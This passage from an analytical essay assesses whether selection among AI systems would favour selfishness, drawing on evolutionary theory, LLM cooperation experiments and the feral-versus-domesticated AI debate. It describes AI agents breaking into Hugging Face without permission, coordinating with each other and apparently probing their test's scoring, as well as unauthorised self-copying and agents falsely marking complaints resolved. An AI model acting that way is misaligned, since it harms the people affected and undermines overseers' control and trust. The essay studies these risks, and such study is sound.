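The Lewontin conditions have no minimum strength, so some selection among AIs is practically guaranteed. Hendrycks concludes that the danger is "not mere speculation" and that only the intensity of selection remains in question. Almost everything in the argument depends on that intensity, but his wording on it varies. He writes in the paper that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development, but in a summary in his slides he writes that it "will dominate" the selection of the most influential AIs.

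The customer-service example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the vendor retrains the agents every quarter and makes one in four corner-cutters careful. The original 300 corner-cutters still leave 1.2 successors each, for a total of 360. Retraining makes 90 of these careful, so 270 corner-cutters remain after the first quarter. After three years, about 85 remain among roughly 3,400 agents, or 2.5%. The habit nearly disappears even though clients favour it and Lewontin's conditions hold throughout. If retraining made only one in ten careful, the 300 would become 324 after the first quarter and the habit would spread.

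Hendrycks would probably reply that the vendor can't afford to retrain its agents. Retraining costs money, and the retrained agents have lower resolution rates, so clients may move to a vendor that doesn't retrain. He also says selection is intense when adaptation is rapid, agents are many and varied, and competition is strong. He expects all three conditions to hold, and says that anyone who considers selection negligible has to argue that adaptation will be slow, variety low and competition weak.

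This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks selection will be negligible, but a reader can accept that selection will be intense and still doubt that it will favour selfishness. Fast turnover and strong competition amplify whatever traits the selectors reward. If clients started reading transcripts, a faster market would eliminate the agents that cut corners sooner.

In a related complaint, Cowen reports that Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80% and asks why such an extreme conclusion rests on verbal argument when biology and economics have many formal models. He wants a model in which people spread the AIs that please them, at least early on, and can use contracts that give an AI reason to do what its employer wants. He adds that if the AIs did no useful work even then, people might stop investing in them. Adding these two conditions to a model doesn't show that selection would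 be benign, because people can be pleased by an agent that deceives them, as the clients in the example are, and a contract can only reward results that someone can check.

Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. They expect that AIs competing for survival and resources over many generations without human supervision would seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. They disagree with him mainly about whether market competition would create anything like those conditions.

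Hendrycks allows that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection. In his wartime example, a side accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe because it would otherwise face certain defeat. An agreement that both sides could verify would remove that reason.

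## Whether selection among AIs would preserve cooperation and morality

Selection can produce cooperation as well as selfishness. It produced vampire bats that regurgitate blood for hungry neighbours, worker ants that never breed, and people who help strangers even when doing so leaves them worse off. If selection made humans cooperative, it might do the same for AIs. Hendrycks answers this objection by going through the mechanisms that biologists think sustain cooperation, and he argues that most of them would lead AIs to help one another but not humans. Each mechanism works only under a certain condition, so we can check his claim one mechanism at a time.

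Suppose an airline's AI agent hands stranded passengers over to a hotel's agent. Tidying a passenger's file first takes the airline's agent 2 units of computing and saves the hotel's agent 5. Biologists call the 2 units the cost (c) and the 5 units the benefit (b). All agents would gain if they all tidied the files they sent, but an agent that receives tidy files and sends messy ones does best. Tidying can last only if enough of the benefit returns to the agent that did it or goes to other agents that also tidy.

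### Repayment and reputation

Direct reciprocity means helping a partner who is likely to return the favour. In the simplest model, two agents meet again with probability w after each encounter, and each stops helping a partner that fails to repay. Agents that follow this rule can avoid being displaced by cheats if wb > c, so in the example w has to be above 0.4.

Two agents that exchange files every minute and log everything would easily pass this test. An agent that can close its account and return under a new name might not, because those it cheated won't recognise it. Between AIs and people, the difficulty is that the AI may gain too little from cooperating. Hendrycks thinks AIs about as capable as a person might find it worth returning our favours, but that far more capable ones would gain little from us. He notes that people seldom cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to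 give back.

Language models already differ in whether they keep cooperating when their partner can no longer repay them. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do badly if both defect. In ten-round games of this kind, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Opus may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, though it may just not reason backwards from the last round. The experiment didn't select among the models, so it doesn't show which disposition would spread. But an AI that no longer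 needed anything from people would be in the same position as a player in the last round, and reciprocity alone would give it no reason to help them.

In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps because the reputation it gains makes others more willing to help it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the standard condition, qb > c, where q is the probability that a helper knows the recipient's record. In the example, q must also exceed 0.4. Even when the condition holds, agents that help everyone, including cheats, do just as well as agents that refuse to help cheats, so these unconditional helpers can become common, and the cheats then return. The norms that prevent this treat refusing to help a cheat as good conduct, so observers must know the recipient's record as well as the helper's. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work showing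 that such norms can break down when observers have private, unreliable information and disagree about who the cheats are.

AIs might track reputations better than people do, because they could publish and read far more records. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language-model agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice, so an agent could benefit from helping only through its reputation. Public gossip was enough to sustain cooperation when each agent read the others' messages before acting.

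Whether reputation protects humans depends on who an agent's customers are. An agent that cheats people loses business if its customers are people who read reviews, but other AIs may keep dealing with it, much as most people will buy from a shopkeeper who eats beef.

### Relatives and copies

Kin selection favours helping those who are likely to carry the same trait. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that help spreads when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks reverses this condition, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. Taken literally, his version would have AIs making sacrifices for humans, since a relatedness of zero is below any positive ratio. His conclusion that kin selection would not lead AIs to help humans still holds, because a relatedness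 near zero fails Hamilton's condition.

Relatedness here measures how much more likely than chance the recipient is to have the trait that makes the helper help. If a share p of the population has the trait, and a helper's partners have it with probability P, then r = (P − p)/(1 − p). Suppose a tenth of booking agents tidy their files. If they deal with partners at random, P is also a tenth and r is 0. If 55% of their partners also tidy, r is 0.5, and tidying spreads because half the recipient's benefit of 5 is more than the helper's loss of 2. If they deal only with identical copies of themselves, r is 1, and any help that does the recipient more good than it does the helper harm will spread.

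Identical copies of an AI agent could be extraordinarily cooperative, because an agent that helps its copies helps the traits they share to spread. An agent might let its operator delete it to free up computing power for a copy that would use it better. A person has neither the agent's weights nor its prompt, so helping her doesn't help those traits spread unless she does something in return.

Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AIs nepotistic towards one another, and remarks that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule is a measure of how much likelier than average two individuals are to share particular variants, not of their overall similarity. Two human strangers have a relatedness of about zero, even though they share nearly all their DNA. Similarly, two agents can run on the same weights and be unrelated with respect to a habit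 that comes from one client's prompt, and agents from rival developers may be no more related to each other than to us. Hamilton's rule therefore supports solidarity among copies, but not among AIs in general.

### When partly moral preferences are stable

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked a related question about motives in *Homo Moralis* (2013): if selection acts on what individuals want, and nobody can see what anyone else wants, which preferences will last? They considered individuals who maximise

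(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x),

where π is the material payoff, x is one's own action and y is the partner's. The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff one would get if the partner did the same as oneself, which is close to Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to act that way. A person with κ = 0 is purely selfish, and a person with κ = 1 asks only the Kantian question. Those in between are *homo moralis*.

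Alger and Weibull proved that, under some technical conditions, the stable degree of morality equals the assortativity of the matching, which is roughly the probability that a carrier of a rare preference meets another carrier. Assortativity is zero when partners meet entirely at random, and selfishness is then stable. If matching isn't entirely random, some morality is stable and purely selfish newcomers can't take over.

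For the booking agent, tidying a file changes the formula's value by κb − c. The agent loses 2 for certain and gives weight κ to the 5 it would receive if its partner tidied too, so it tidies when κ is above 0.4. Since the stable κ equals the assortativity, this condition is Hamilton's rule again, stated in terms of motives.

This is the most encouraging of the formal results, because partly moral agents can be stable without anyone selecting for morality or enforcing it. Software agents may well deal disproportionately with their own kind, since firms buy many copies of the same agent. It is less clear whether people would benefit. An agent that asked the Kantian question of every partner would treat humans well, but one that asked it only of its own kind would do better wherever it could gain by exploiting humans, and an agent can easily tell a human from a copy of itself. The theorem also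 assumes that preferences are hidden, so other preferences might be stable among agents that could read one another's code.

### Competition between groups

Group selection occurs when groups with more cooperators outgrow or replace other groups. For cooperation to spread this way, new groups have to resemble the ones they came from, and the advantage cooperative groups have over other groups has to outweigh the advantage cheats have within each group. In a simple model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006), selection is weak and groups occasionally split and displace others. Cooperation spreads in this model if b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups. The booking agents have a b/c ratio of 2.5, so tidying spreads among twenty groups of up to ten agents, where the threshold is 1.5, but disappears among ten groups of up to 300, where the threshold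 is 31.

Firms that run small teams of agents and copy the best teams could select for teamwork. Hendrycks thinks this would make things worse for humans, because agents that cooperate with each other may still be hostile to outsiders, just as chimpanzees are often generous within their troop but merciless towards other troops. He also thinks a group containing humans would lose to an all-AI group unless the humans contributed something.

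Selection imposed from outside can stop a faster competitor from eliminating a slower one. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment with 60 small wells of bacteria, each starting with equal numbers of a red strain and a faster-growing green strain. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded half the wells and used each of the others to seed two new ones. Green had taken over every well after 35 rounds when they picked the surviving wells at random, but both strains survived when they kept the wells closest to an even mixture. The red strain didn't have to become more productive, because the experimenters were selecting for the mixture. A government or a customer that insisted on firms with people in them could protect slower humans in the same way, but only while that requirement lasted.

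### Humans and AIs as one evolutionary individual

Rainey expects that long enough selection on pairs in such an experiment would make the partners dependent on each other, so the weaker one would not need outside protection. He proposes that the same could happen to humans and AI. Each child would receive an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, and society would require people to carry these devices. The human-AI pairs would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parent pairs, so selection could act on each pair as a unit.

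Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a 2025 opinion piece. Their main precedent is the complex cell, which began when two free-living microbes merged. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their suggestion that AI could become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". An AI that could reproduce only when its human did would have a stronger evolutionary reason to keep that human alive and fertile than reciprocity would give it.

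Selection on families would be slow, though, because human generations take about 25 years. An AI variant that also learned to copy itself from device to device would spread through the population long before that selection had much effect. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accepts that AI lineages which reproduce independently may develop conflicting interests. Keeping them aligned would then require policing, sanctions or the freedom to choose partners.

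The same paper describes a faster route, in which a company could encode its routines in an AI system and copy the system into new branches that each recruit their own staff. Markets would then select among combinations of business and AI, and Rainey expects such firms to choose and keep people according to how well they comply. Humans and AIs would still cooperate, but on terms that most people would not choose.

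A merger also doesn't guarantee a good position for the partner that started it. One of the two ancient microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Hochberg says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since in many of life's great transitions the parts lost some autonomy and more stable forms of organisation resulted. But that stability benefits the whole, and humans, unlike mitochondria, have projects of their own to lose.

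### What humans can offer

The comparison with ravens leaves out trade. David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that a party can gain by trading with another even if it is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can draft 100 contracts or inspect 10 roofs, while a person can draft one contract or inspect one roof. In the time it takes to inspect one roof, the AI could draft 10 contracts and the person could draft only one. If the AI drafts five contracts for the person in exchange for each roof inspection, both gain.

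Ricardo's argument gives very capable AIs a reason to trade with people, but it has limits. The gain from trade might be smaller than the trouble of dealing with someone so slow, or the AI might build a cheap robot to inspect roofs instead. The argument also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. An AI that could take the land and electricity people use would trade only if trading were worth more to it than taking them.

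People can also offer an AI agent more copies of itself. In many partnerships between species, each side can drop a bad partner for a better one, which biologists call partner choice. A client who decides which agents to order again has the same power, and it doesn't depend on the client being clever or productive. An agent far more capable than the client could still leave no successors if the client cancels the contract.

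Hendrycks's case against reciprocity is therefore strongest after people have lost control over which AIs are copied, and he has to argue separately that they will lose it. While people keep that control, helping them can be the best way for an AI lineage to spread. But people can only reward behavior they notice, and the clients in the customer-service example never noticed that complaints were being ignored.

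### Experiments with language models

Several researchers have tested whether language-model agents evolve cooperation among themselves. In the best-known early experiment, by Vallinder and Hughes, twelve agents each started with 10 units and took turns donating to partners they would never meet again. The recipient got two units for every unit donated. Donors could see what the recipient had last given and a little of what earlier partners had done. After twelve rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. The experiment ran for ten generations.

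In experiments by Vallinder and Hughes, donations rose in societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, barely changed with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five runs. The first generation gave away at least half of its resources on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. When agents could spend resources to punish others, the Claude societies became richer. The Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

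Selection may not have caused the Claude result. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model may have tended to write kinder strategies, which would be a transmission bias. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) show how to check for this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, though they studied arithmetic, not cooperation. They replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that used rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts, and ran a control that removed and copied agents at random. Average accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to justify including such a control.

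The experiment also suggests how cooperation could disappear without anyone selecting against it. In a market that charged agents for each piece of text they produced and didn't penalise mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. If tidying a file for a stranger takes extra text, a market that rewards brevity could eliminate that behaviour too.

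Newer models give mixed results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated a design from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis and colleagues, 2025) with four recent models. Under each of three kinds of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Simulated populations of twelve agents, four of each attitude, then evolved. Agents that scored better left more copies, and each simulation ran until one attitude had taken over.

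Aggression won between 2% and 27% of the time across the twelve combinations of model and prompt, less than the one-third expected by chance. When Zúñiga Bolívar flipped 10% of moves at random, aggression did better in all twelve combinations and won more than a third of the time in three. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, which is close to ideal for direct reciprocity, and the results with noise show how much the cooperators depended on reading each other's moves correctly.

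Willis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested three recent models in three games in which a whole group shares a fund, a risk or a resource. They let users copy whichever setups earned most. Larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor in all three games. With groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

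Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the size of the population or the method of selection explains the disagreement. The games probably matter as well. In a long match between two players, an agent can punish a cheat by refusing to help it, but in a large group, an agent that stops contributing hurts cooperators as well as cheats.

The results also vary between models. GPT-4o was the least cooperative of the three models Vallinder and Hughes tested, while GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four Zúñiga Bolívar tested. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that replaced its agents with the next version might immediately change their willingness to cooperate by more than selection would over many generations.

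The AIs in these experiments interacted only with other AIs, so high scores mean that they treated each other well. The same ability to cooperate could be bad for people. Vallinder and Hughes point out, for example, that we wouldn't want agents from competing firms to cooperate to fix prices.

### Whether smarter agents would be more moral

There is another hope, which doesn't depend on cooperation paying. Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* that people have extended moral concern over time from family and tribe to other nations and races, and more intelligent AIs might carry the process further. Hendrycks replies that this would keep us safe only if three premises were all true:

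1. Moral claims are true or false, and reason can discover which.
2. The true ones are good for humans when AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know them will act on them.

He argues that it would be foolish to bet the future on all three of these being true, though he doesn't claim that any is false. On the second, he argues that a utilitarian AI, which aims at the greatest total pleasure, might conclude that humans use too much space and energy and that digital minds would enjoy the resources more. A Kantian AI would refuse to kill us or lie to us but might not care whether our lives went well. AIs that followed John Rawls's proposal to choose a society's rules as if they didn't know their own place in it might still leave humans out, just as people who try this rarely imagine that they might be cows.

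The second premise, though, is about our safety, not whether AIs would be moral. If the true morality favoured replacing us, an AI that acted on it would be dangerous to us even though it was doing the right thing. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd has some reason to doubt that this kind of utilitarianism is the true morality, which makes the premise a little more plausible than Hendrycks suggests.

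Selection adds a fourth requirement. An AI that discovers and follows the right morality must not leave so few successors as a result that less scrupulous AIs replace it. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem, since it also helps unscrupulous AIs.

On the other hand, AIs could be decent even if none of the three premises is true. Most people learn honesty from those around them, not from moral theory, and a model trained on human writing may pick up something similar whether or not moral claims are objectively true. Because such a model would have inherited its morals rather than discovered them, its successors would keep them only if training passed them on and the people choosing between models didn't prefer ones that lacked them.

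## Whether engineered and centrally trained AI evolves like wild organisms

A developer that dislikes something about its model can try to remove it from the next one. Nothing like that happens among wild animals, so lessons from lions and cuckoos may not carry over to AI, even if AI systems meet the Lewontin conditions. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* offers a more exact way to make the comparison, which Boudry and Friederich use in their reply to Hendrycks. The book treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully traits pass to offspring and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Most animal populations are clearly Darwinian. Marginal cases include an empire that outgrows its neighbours without reproducing and a computer virus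 that copies itself perfectly and so never produces anything new.

### Where AI falls in Darwinian space

Natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. In complex cells, DNA copying produces at most about one lasting error per ten billion base pairs per generation. Computers can copy a model's weights at least as reliably, but people create most of the variation in AI by fine-tuning models and rewriting prompts, so copying errors hardly matter. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether he expects variation to come from accidents or designers.

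Selection can work even when prompts are rewritten quite loosely. In the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, the language model that rewrote successful agents' prompts could add or drop whole sentences. In the version that charged agents for the text they produced, all twenty final agents still descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs. That never happened in the random control, which replaced agents at about the same rate.

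AI can also change more abruptly than wild populations, which mostly change in small steps. A developer can replace a whole architecture at once, which can wipe out whatever earlier rounds of selection had built up. Such a change can also introduce a harmful trait fully formed, which small mutations rarely do.

AI developers also constantly borrow from each other's systems. An animal gets its genes from its parents, so its family tree keeps branching, but a company can take ideas from both a rival's latest product and one abandoned years ago. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as the lineages become tangled. This seems too strong, because bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Borrowing makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but it can help a particular trait spread. If a rival vendor copies the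 corner-cutting prompt, the prompt can stay in use even if the vendor that wrote it goes bankrupt.

The biggest difference is that engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and increasingly AI systems propose and test changes to themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how this affects the speed of evolution. In the model, agents choose between two actions, and the state of the environment determines which one succeeds. If agents keep whatever behaviour they inherit, the population improves only as the better-adapted ones multiply, which can take arbitrarily long when those are rare. If learning is effective enough, adaptation is faster when agents learn and pass on what they have learned, and faster again when they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

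Foresight speeds up evolution in this model but doesn't improve the outcome. If the two states are equally likely, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when half its agents choose each action, because some will then succeed in either state. If the test the agents use to judge their variants wrongly favours an 80–20 split, more searching only gets them to that split sooner, and their long-run growth per generation is then a fifth lower than it could be. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such a mistake, though perhaps slowly. But selection would favour whatever grows fastest, which may not be what the designers wanted either.

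AI development therefore differs greatly from evolution in the wild, but the differences have more to do with how quickly and by what route traits spread than with whether those traits are good for us.

### The case that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich think it matters most whether intelligent agents guide the selection. GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build, release and discard, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed in the wild. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or refuse to breed from them, so aggression is a serious handicap for a spaniel, even though it might help a wolf. Developers have similar reasons to get rid of models that deceive people or resist correction. General-purpose AI might face more of this pressure than other products, because testers and regulators will examine it for many different uses.

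Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AI systems to be lethal, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Breeders can also get results they never wanted, since for most of history they didn't know how inheritance worked. Some varieties of potato turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Boudry and Friederich accept that developers who can't see inside their models are in a similar position, but they argue that selection by people who don't understand the mechanism is still very different from selection that nobody directs.

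An intelligent AI might pretend to be docile to survive the selection process. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with this plan must already be selfish, so the plan can't explain how selfishness evolved. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require deceptiveness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This reply answers the argument about scheming AIs, but it works less well for the corner-cutting agents, which have no plan and spread because clients judge them by the wrong metric.

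Their reassurance also applies only while humans control how AIs reproduce, since they agree with Hendrycks about the danger of feral AI. They can't rule out that someone will accidentally release AIs or deliberately make them compete for survival. They take their example of such a contest from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners program it to build their offspring.

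Boudry and Friederich suggest that even escaped AIs might not evolve blindly, since intelligent ones would plan their own successors. That may be true, but it offers people little protection, because the AIs would choose successors for their own purposes and people would have no say. Such selection would be guided, but AI is domesticated only if humans do the guiding.

### Objections that rest on other premises

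Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, raised a different doubt in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), arguing that people apply the word "evolution" too freely. Building a complex adaptation takes many rounds of selection, with copying faithful enough to preserve each small gain. Corporations differ and some outlast others, but they don't produce close copies of themselves, so selection among them can't accumulate much.

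The point about copying applies less to AI, because software copies well, but the point about the number of rounds still applies. If one agent in a million had the corner-cutting habit, and such agents left 1.2 successors for every one that a careful agent left, the habit would need 76 rounds to reach half the population. At one round per quarter, that is nineteen years. But the agents in this example already know how to cut corners, so selection only has to spread the habit. A model trained on human writing starts with many complex behaviours, including the ability to write a convincing lie. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against the idea that selection will build an elaborate survival instinct from nothing than against the idea that it will spread a behaviour that training has already supplied.

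In a 2019 article that Boudry and Friederich cite, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to survive or dominate. Humans have such drives because natural selection gave them to our ancestors, and AI has no such ancestry. This is a good argument against assuming that a clever machine must be ambitious, but it can't settle the dispute with Hendrycks, who denies the premise about ancestry. If selection did come to shape AI, Zador and LeCun's account of where drives come from would be a reason to worry.

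Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that all values originate in the need of living things to keep rebuilding themselves or die. An animal's dislike of bitterness, for example, makes it spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has nothing comparable at stake. If the power fails, it stops, and the data centre's staff restart it. Because people select AI for usefulness, Heylighen expects it to become submissive and sycophantic. He thinks the real danger is that it will agree with users' unrealistic or unhealthy beliefs.

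This may explain why today's chatbots don't seem to mind being switched off. But a thing can evolve without wanting anything or maintaining itself. Viruses evolve, though they have no metabolism and depend on their host's cells, much as a model depends on a data centre. Selection for usefulness is also less comforting than it sounds, because buyers can only select for what looks useful to them.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* draws on another objection, from the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that no whole system is trying to survive. A single AI product may run dozens of models for a few seconds each, with no lasting entity connecting them. His premise is about what gets selected, so it would hold even if copying were faithful and selection ran for millions of rounds.

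Selection among components still counts as evolutionary selection, and clients who choose whole agents indirectly choose among the agents' prompts. But Drexler's point weakens the inference from a component spreading well to an agent wanting to survive. The agents that carry a successful prompt may exist for seconds and have nothing to gain from its success.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. This resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but *Evolvable AI* expresses much more concern about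 breeding.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI development with the breeding of farm animals and crops. Farmers bred for traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on their ability to control the animals and plants. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. The paper also doubts that AI has to surpass us before it can harm us, because the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

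Boudry replied in an essay (Quillette's version is dated 19 May) and then condensed it into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. In the essay, he pointed out that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs are now far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He thinks a desire to escape would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

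The chess example is limited because a program that improves at chess learns nothing about its operators or the computer it runs on, whereas an agent that improves at writing software may also get better at defeating software controls. Boudry is right that ability and motive are different, but selecting for ability makes any mistake about motives more harmful. Developers can make such mistakes even if evolution plays no part.

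He also argued that the deception that researchers report in language models mostly comes from the models' ability to continue a story, and that developers retrain models that show it. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code, uses tests that people chose. Yet he thinks some AIs will probably go feral, through accident or malice. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs hunting the feral ones.

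In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argued that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. A hypothetical agent that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks would pass a test of 10,000 tasks about nine times out of ten. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

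The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. According to the reply, this ability did not come from evolution, but it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution also harms people. He blames opposition to nuclear power for billions of tonnes of avoidable emissions. He grants that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might deserve a special rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He compares judging AIs by their behaviour to what breeders did with dogs for millennia. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a breeder's misjudgment affects one dog or at worst a litter, while a vendor can install the same hidden fault in every copy of an AI on the same day.

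More boldly, Boudry argues that a deployed language model can't gain from deception as a biological deceiver does, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This would be true if developers and customers ignored how models behaved in use, but it is false wherever customers reorder the agents that impress them. The corner-cutting agents leave more successors because clients believe that what they mark "resolved" has been resolved.

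By the end, both sides agreed that feral AI would be dangerous and that domesticated AI can do harm. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how close today's systems are to going feral, which neither side had a way to measure. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, Rana and Singh (2026) similarly complained that regulators can't do much with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

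### Many breeders with conflicting aims

*Evolvable AI* objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. When anyone can copy and modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, which the paper said looked "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answered that most domestication worked this way. Thousands of people bred dogs and crops with no common plan and produced great variety. He thinks a wide range of breeders makes it less likely that AIs will all converge on selfishness.

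Conflicting aims do protect against traits that the breeders disagree about. Suppose shops want friendly agents, airlines want fast ones and phone companies want cheap ones. Their agents will come to differ in manner, speed and price, as Boudry expects. But if all three judge agents by resolution rate, corner-cutting will spread in all three markets, and agents of every kind will close complaints too early.

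The collapse of accuracy in the market that charged for text suggests that a shared cost could have the same effect as a shared mistake. Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents how payment worked, so no agent could have schemed to exploit the rule. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy correlated with the amount of text at 0.82. Breeders who otherwise disagree all have to pay for computing, so traits that happen to be expensive could decline in all their lineages.

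Having many breeders also makes a trait harder to remove. A developer can withdraw a model that it alone controls, but if a hundred firms have copies, the model survives unless all of them delete it. Boudry says that when bad actors breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes. He is right about who deserves the blame, but blaming a firm doesn't remove its copy of the model, and no one intended the loss of accuracy in the experiment.

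### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. That August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

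OpenAI had clearly lost control of what its agents were doing, but by the usual criterion, whether they were feral depends on whether it had also lost control of their reproduction. We can't tell from the number of agents that joined whether joining led to more successors. Agents with similar training and the same task may also behave alike without having inherited anything from one another.

The messages are the best candidate for inheritance. If an agent posted a plan and others adopted it, the plan was spreading by imitation. To show this, an investigator would have to find that agents that had read the messages were more likely to join than similar agents that hadn't. Selection would also require some versions of the plan to spread more widely than others because of what they contained. Even then, only the plan would be evolving, within a single group of agents over a few days, with no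 lineage of agents involved.

What OpenAI did with its next models matters more for evolution. If it had missed the attack and trained later models to imitate the agents that scored best, those models might have inherited the tendency. Instead it contained the agents, and in August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. If these events changed the agents' fitness at all, they probably lowered it, because people intervened.

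The incident is therefore poor evidence that AI has begun to evolve in the wild, but it shows that AI agents can take serious unauthorised actions while people still control which ones get copied. It also makes Drexler's picture less comforting than Boudry thinks, since hundreds of agents attacked a company together, apparently without any of them needing a drive to survive.

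## Mathematical models of selection on AI values

In April 2023, Tyler Cowen complained on Marginal Revolution that Hendrycks's argument had no formal model. He thought building one might help people find "outs", such as contracts between people and AIs, which he wanted the model to include. How well these contracts worked would depend on the AI's attitude to risk. People could perhaps get an AI that didn't mind risk to do exactly what they wanted, but one that disliked risk would do too little work.

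Six months later Cowen posted the abstract of an economic model by Ely and Szentes (2023), *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, which was less optimistic than he had hoped. In the model, profit-seeking firms use AI to automate production, including the production and promotion of more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can then displace machines that serve efficiency. Unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, human consumption falls to catastrophic levels in the only stable outcome. The economy might take a very long time to reach that outcome.

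### Selection and retraining in one example

The simplest model of selection is the replicator equation. For two kinds of agent it is

p′ = p · w₁ / w̄

where p is the share of agents that cut corners, p′ is their share one generation later, w₁ is their fitness (the average number of successors each one leaves), and w̄ is the average fitness of all agents. If careful agents have fitness w₂, then w̄ = p w₁ + (1 − p) w₂. A variant's share grows when its fitness is above the average and shrinks when it is below.

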